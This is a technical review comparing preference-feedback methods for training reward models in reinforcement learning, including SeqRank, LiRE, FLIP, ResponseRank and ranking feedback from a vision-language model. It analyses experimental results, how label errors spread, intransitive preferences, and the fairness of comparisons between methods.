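The pairwise column in both tables shows results for Meta-Reward-Net with ordinary comparisons. Hwang and colleagues also ran SeqRank on top of PEBBLE and report the results in the supplement. They cite SURF, but the main paper has no experiment that compares SeqRank with SURF or combines them, so it is unclear whether adding SURF's machine-made labels to SeqRank's inferred ones would improve learning.

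We can't infer that SeqRank would beat SURF from its win over Meta-Reward-Net and Meta-Reward-Net's win over SURF, because the two papers mostly used different numbers of answers. Liu and colleagues gave Meta-Reward-Net 100 answers for button press and 1,000 each for opening the door and the drawer. The SeqRank experiments used 10,000 for button press, 10,000 for the door and 20,000 for the drawer. Of the nine tasks that the papers share, only hammer had the same number of answers in both. Meta-Reward-Net's lead over PEBBLE and SURF had already narrowed at 2,000 answers, so it might disappear at 10,000.

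The baseline may also pick pairs differently from the published Meta-Reward-Net. Liu and colleagues asked about pairs on which their reward models disagreed. Hwang and colleagues describe conventional comparison as random sampling and don't say in the main paper which rule their baseline followed. If it picked pairs at random, SeqRank's advantage over the published Meta-Reward-Net could be smaller than the table suggests. This could matter most on the quadruped, which contributes most of the locomotion gain, because picking uncertain pairs is known to help on a four-legged walker.

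### Tests with people

The simulated experiments used far more answers than one volunteer could provide. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer, so humanoid walk's 40,000 answers would take between 33 and 56 hours. Hwang and colleagues used far fewer answers in their human study. Five participants trained the policy and reward model from scratch with 200 answers. Another 30 gave 20 answers each to fine-tune models already trained on simulated feedback.

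In the cheetah run task, Hwang and colleagues asked each participant to make the cheetah run as fast as it could. Participants mostly judged clips by how far the cheetah moved. This favours transitive preferences, because distance is easy to see and puts the clips in a single order. People who have to weigh speed against smoothness or safety might be less consistent.

When people trained agents from scratch, root comparison earned 47.7% more true reward than pairwise comparison, and sequential comparison earned 38.6% more. Both also beat pairwise comparison in the fine-tuning test. The gains from scratch are much larger than those on the same task with the same number of simulated answers, which were 7.1% for root comparison and 3.7% for sequential comparison. Perhaps people answer more accurately when they have already seen one of the two clips, a benefit that a simulated teacher can't show.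 Individual differences could also explain much of the gap, since only five people trained agents from scratch.

Participants then rated their satisfaction from one to five, where a higher score also meant less stress. The averages were 2.20 for pairwise comparison, 3.00 for sequential and 3.93 for root. These scores probably come from the 30 people who fine-tuned models, because 35 whole-number ratings cannot average 3.93. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite so far.

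These satisfaction scores are the most direct evidence that SeqRank makes the work easier for people, and the gap between pairwise and root comparison is large for a five-point scale. Hwang and colleagues call all the differences statistically significant, but they give only an average p-value, 0.035. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people had no real preference between the methods, and an average doesn't show how strong the evidence is for any one difference. The scores also don't measure how accurately or quickly people answered.

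### A real robot arm

In the last experiment, a UR-5 industrial robot arm had to move a block from a random starting point to a target. At each step, the arm moved a fixed distance in one of eight directions. Hwang and colleagues trained the policy for 20,000 steps in simulation and then for 3,000 steps on the real arm. They reset the reward model before the second stage, so the arm started with the policy learned in simulation but not the learned reward.

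| Method | Answers | Success rate | True reward | Episode length | Reward model accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise | 800 | 34.4% | 17.1 | 29.6 | 75.8% |
| Sequential | 800 | 41.0% | 20.1 | 28.4 | 80.9% |
| Root | 800 | 50.5% | 25.9 | 27.9 | 84.9% |

Root comparison did best on every measure but still failed in about half of its attempts. The paper doesn't report standard deviations or the number of repeated training runs for these results, so we can't calculate how much of the difference is due to chance.

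The accuracy column matters for the theory, which predicts that more labels help the reward model fit faster. Root comparison's reward model made 15.1% errors, compared with 24.2% for pairwise comparison. The main paper doesn't specify which pairs the researchers tested, and this affects how to interpret the difference. Inferred pairs tend to be easy, so testing each method on its own training pairs would favour SeqRank, while testing both on the same new pairs would be fair.

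## What happens when answers are wrong, and do fuller rankings work better?

A wrong answer mislabels one pair in pairwise comparison, but SeqRank can also mislabel other pairs by inferring their labels from that answer. The damage depends mostly on which pairs people get wrong. Hwang and colleagues used a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes, so their simulations can't show how much this matters. Their human participants probably made some mistakes, and SeqRank still helped.

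### How mistakes spread

If sequential comparison of three segments in a row gives two answers that go the same way, the program infers a label comparing the first and third. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, however different the segments are.

Of the six possible orderings, two rise or fall steadily. The inferred label is then right if both answers are right (probability 0.81) and wrong if both are wrong (0.01). In the other four orderings, the middle segment is the best or the worst of the three, so correct answers would imply nothing about the other two. A single mistake makes them look like a run. In each of these orderings, a mistake on one question produces a correct label by luck (0.09), and a mistake on the other produces a wrong one (0.09). The share of inferred labels that are wrong is

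$$\frac{2\times 0.01+4\times 0.09}{2\times 0.82+4\times 0.18}=\frac{0.38}{2.36}\approx 16\%$$

But people are more likely to confuse similar clips. Suppose the person never confuses the best of the three with the worst, but gets neighbours in quality wrong 15% of the time. Two of the three possible pairs are neighbours, so 10% of answers are still wrong on average. Now the only possible mistake in the last four orderings is the lucky one, and a wrong inferred label needs two mistakes in a steady run:

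$$\frac{2\times 0.15^2}{2\times(0.85^2+0.15^2)+4\times 0.15}=\frac{0.045}{2.09}\approx 2\%$$

With this kind of teacher, the inferred labels are more reliable than the answers themselves, because they span wider gaps.

Root comparison is more vulnerable to wrong answers, since a challenger that wrongly wins is ranked above everything in the tree. In the earlier ten-segment example, suppose the person wrongly prefers the seventh segment (reward 3) to the root (reward 8). The program then infers that the seventh segment also beats the segments with rewards 5, 6 and 4. The next segment (reward 7) correctly beats the seventh, but the program wrongly infers that it also beats the old root. One wrong answer therefore produces five wrong labels. It also raises the feedback efficiency, because the total number of labels increases from 26 to 37.

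This effect gets large in long sessions. With 100 questions answered by coin flip, root comparison would produce about 2,575 labels on average, compared with 192 from a perfect teacher. Sequential comparison would produce only about 200 from coin flips, because runs stay short.

A new calculation gives the damage for a teacher with a constant 10% error rate. Let $u$ be a segment's quality as a percentile, from 0 to 1, and $F(u)$ the long-run probability that the root's quality is below $u$. A challenger of quality $u$ becomes the root with probability $0.9F(u)+0.1(1-F(u))$. A root of quality $u$ loses its place to a random challenger with probability $0.9(1-u)+0.1u$. In the long run, roots of each quality must appear as often as they disappear, so

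$$F'(u)\,(0.9-0.8u)=0.1+0.8F(u)$$

In this solution, a challenger of quality $u$ becomes the root with probability $0.09/(0.9-0.8u)$. Averaged over all challengers, this is about 25%, and the root's average quality is only around the 82nd percentile. A session of 100 answers would produce roughly 1,300 labels, nearly a third of them wrong. If people make mistakes only on close pairs, a challenger that wrongly wins is nearly as good as the root, and most of its inferred labels are correct. The case for root comparison therefore depends on people rarely getting clear differences wrong.

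### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some preferences violate transitivity even when the person makes no mistakes. Suppose someone judges clips of a running robot on speed, smoothness and safety, and prefers whichever clip wins on two of the three:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Smoothness | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

This person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No single score can represent that, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all three answers would give the clips equal scores and predict 50% for each pair.

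SeqRank would infer from the first two answers that A beats C without having the person compare the two, even though the person would choose C. Choi and colleagues suggest that future work could collect feedback on several dimensions and build a separate ranking for each. This would work in the example because each criterion gives a consistent order, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the criteria when training the policy.

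### Why would inferred labels help at all?

Even when every answer is right, inferred labels add no new information from the person, so any benefit needs another explanation.

Choi and colleagues argue that overlapping pairs convey how strong a preference is. If a person ranks C above B and B above A, the preference for C over A must be stronger than the preference for C over B. Independent pairs can't show this because each segment appears in only one comparison.

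This probably doesn't fully explain the benefit of inferred labels, though. The two direct answers already imply the same order of strengths, since any model that fits them puts A and C further apart than B and C. Unlike answers about independent pairs, they share segment B. The labels also don't show the size of each step. True rewards of 1, 2 and 10 produce the same three labels as true rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

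The extra, inferred label does speed up early learning, but it makes little difference later. Suppose the model starts with equal scores for all three segments and the loss is averaged over pairs. The gradient that widens each score gap between neighbours in the ranking is then 0.33 with the inferred label and 0.25 without it. Once both gaps have grown to 1, the gradient is slightly smaller with the label (0.129) than without it (0.134).

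A more mundane possibility is that more labels simply mean more gradient steps (updates to the reward model), as in the convergence argument of Hwang and colleagues. If so, training longer on independent pairs would have the same effect.

### LiRE builds a complete ranking

Choi and colleagues designed Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE) to get more out of overlapping pairs. SeqRank leaves many pairs of segments unordered, whereas LiRE places every new segment in one ranked list. It finds the place by binary insertion:

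1. Ask the person to compare the new segment with one from the middle of the list.
2. If the two are equally good, put the new segment in the same group.
3. Otherwise, discard the half of the list that the answer rules out and repeat the search in the other half.
4. When no groups remain to search, insert the new segment there as a group of its own.

For example, to place a segment with reward 7 in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, the person compares it with 4, then 6, then 8, and these three answers give seven labels.

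A list of $M$ segments orders all $M(M-1)/2$ pairs and needs on the order of $M\log M$ answers, so the labels per answer grow with the length of the list. Without ties, the growth is slow. 100 answers are enough to rank about 26 segments, which gives 325 pairs, or 3.3 per answer. In the experiments, ties greatly reduced the number of answers needed to build a list. The simulated teacher called two segments equal if their total rewards differed by less than 12.5, and the average list had only 9.3 groups. Choi and colleagues found that each segment needed about two comparisons.

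| Measured with 500 answers | SeqRank | LiRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups per ranked list | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Labelled pairs per answer | 2.20 | 11.33 |
| New segments per answer | 1.00 | 0.47 |

LiRE therefore learns from about 240 different segments, compared with 500 for SeqRank and 1,000 for independent pairs. By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers to keep its number of segments from falling further.

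### How LiRE and SeqRank compare

The experiments were offline, meaning the agent learned only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They included the sequential variant of SeqRank but not root comparison, which did best in the original experiments.

LiRE also changes the formula for preferences. It replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the totals themselves, which it keeps positive:

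$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\hat R(\sigma^1)+\hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

Under this "linear score", a model fits the same preferences using the exponentials of the old totals. This stretches the differences among the best segments, which may give the policy a clearer target. Any of the three methods can use either formula. The table shows success rates with 500 answers, averaged over eight Meta-World tasks.

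| Score | Independent pairs | SeqRank, sequential | LiRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.9% |
| Linear | 53.7% | 61.8% | 74.8% |

With the linear score, LiRE beat SeqRank by 13 points, and by 15 points with 1,000 answers. With the usual exponential score, LiRE did slightly worse than SeqRank, almost entirely because of one task, pulling a lever. So fuller rankings alone don't explain LiRE's lead. More than half of the 13-point lead also comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where LiRE succeeded 79% of the time and SeqRank 24%. On the sweep task, SeqRank did better with either number of answers.

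Longer lists seem to help when the score is linear. On two tasks, Choi and colleagues varied the number of answers per list in LiRE while keeping the total at 500. Using a single list of 500 instead of two answers per list raised success from 59% to 78% on a button task and from 70% to 99% on the lever task. SeqRank scored 55% and 74%, close to LiRE with two answers per list.

These results don't rule out the explanation based on gradient steps. Choi and colleagues trained each reward model for 300 passes through its labels, in batches of 512. The 500 independent pairs fit in one batch, so that model got about 300 updates, while the model trained on LiRE's roughly 5,700 pairs got about 3,600. When they trained for 5,000 passes, the result for independent pairs with the exponential score rose from 40% to 57%, which is better than LiRE's 46% after 300 passes, a broadly similar number of updates.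 LiRE reached 75% after 5,000 passes, but with nearly 60,000 updates. A fair test would give every method the same number of updates, and would also train one model on SeqRank's direct answers alone.

LiRE held up well when Choi and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the simulated answers. Its success fell less than that of independent pairs, and on the lever task, LiRE with 30% errors beat independent pairs with none. The test did not include SeqRank. LiRE may resist errors partly because later answers limit their effect. If the person wrongly prefers a new segment to the middle one but then answers correctly, the search places it just above the middle instead of at the top. In root comparison, later answers do not limit a wrong win in this way.

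In a small human test, one of the paper's authors gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. With the exponential score, policies trained on independent pairs succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 41% for SeqRank and 78% for LiRE. With the linear score, the figures were 43%, 74% and 91%. LiRE's large lead with the exponential score conflicts with the simulated average, and answers from one person who knew the methods aren't enough to show which result is more typical.

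### The cost of waiting

The questions in sequential comparison are fixed in advance, so a program can send different ones to different people at the same time. With root comparison and LiRE, the program has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. In LiRE, the answer determines which half of the list to search next.

This hardly matters with one person, because a computer can choose the next question almost instantly, but it does matter when many people label at once. A program can then run several trees or lists in parallel, but each will be shorter and give fewer labels per answer. If several people share one sequential chain instead, the inferred labels assume that preferences are transitive across people, who may disagree.

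Choi and colleagues acknowledge the delay but reply that LiRE with 200 answers outperformed independent pairs with 1,000. The average success rate over the eight tasks was 66% for LiRE and 44% for independent pairs. However, LiRE used the linear score in that comparison and the independent pairs used the exponential one, so the ranked lists account for only part of the gap.

### Connecting the feedback sessions

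Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLIP* that SeqRank provides no information about how segments from different feedback sessions compare, which can leave the reward model with fragmented information. Their Global Tree extends SeqRank by combining preferences from all sessions in one structure. During training, FLIP switches between the Global Tree and ordinary pairwise comparison, depending on which has worked better so far. They report that linking sessions made the reward model converge faster and that switching improved performance further.

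Such links may add only a modest number of labels. With a perfect teacher and segments of steady average quality, replacing ten trees of ten answers with one tree of 100 answers adds only about 20% more labels. If the agent improves between sessions, new segments will beat old ones more often and the gain will be larger, but many of the extra labels will be easy comparisons between good segments and much worse earlier ones. A shared tree would also carry a wrong answer from one session into the next.

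The decision to switch methods implies that inferred labels don't always help. Pairwise comparison gives the reward model about twice as many different segments per answer, which may help more than extra labels at some stages of training.

### Measuring strength directly

If strength of preference is what helps, a program could also estimate it from something other than the order of the segments. *ResponseRank* ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, using signals such as how quickly a person answered or how many people agreed. It ranks them only within groups where the signal is comparable, such as one person's answers, because some people answer faster than others. The reward model then learns to predict a larger gap between winner and loser when the preference is stronger. It uses the Plackett-Luce formula, with this gap in place of a segment's score.

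This adds information that SeqRank's inferred labels lack. In tests with artificial data, *ResponseRank* needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On preferences between texts, using agreement among four annotators raised the score on a standard benchmark by 3.0 points, but measuring agreement requires several people per comparison. Response times did not help there, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other fields. Annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

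The evidence is weaker for control tasks like those in the SeqRank paper. With 5,000 comparisons and simulated preference strengths, policies generally improved in four environments, but the differences were often within the margin of error. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) infer preference strength from a different question, which of two pairs is easier to compare. This also lets the person avoid the close pairs that cause most mistakes.

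### Rankings from a vision-language model

SeqRank asks for one comparison at a time because ranking many clips strains a person's memory. That reason is weaker when a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judges the clips. Longer rankings also have better theoretical support than they did when SeqRank appeared. In 2025, Lee and colleagues gave the first guarantee for ranking feedback that explicitly improves with the number of options ranked. They also showed that error can't shrink faster than in proportion to $d/(K\sqrt T)$, where $d$ is the number of features, $K$ the largest number of options per question and $T$ the number of questions.

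Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested longer rankings by having GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five still images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. The reward model then learned either from the whole ranking, with the Plackett-Luce formula, or from all the pairs that ranking implied. Every method in the table made four queries per training round. Each figure is the average of a method's success rates on three Meta-World tasks.

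| Images per query | Implied pairs | Trained on pairs | Trained on whole rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 55% | – |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 45% |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 58% |
| 5 | 10 | 48% | 54% |

Ten labels per query did no better than one, but the noise in the results could hide a real benefit, since there were five runs per task and standard errors of up to 22 points. Pairwise labels did best at opening a drawer, while rankings did best at closing a door and pressing a button. At equal ranking sizes, Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ways of training after correcting for multiple tests. They suggest that longer rankings may require the model to compare images that look too similar, which would make some of the additional labels wrong.
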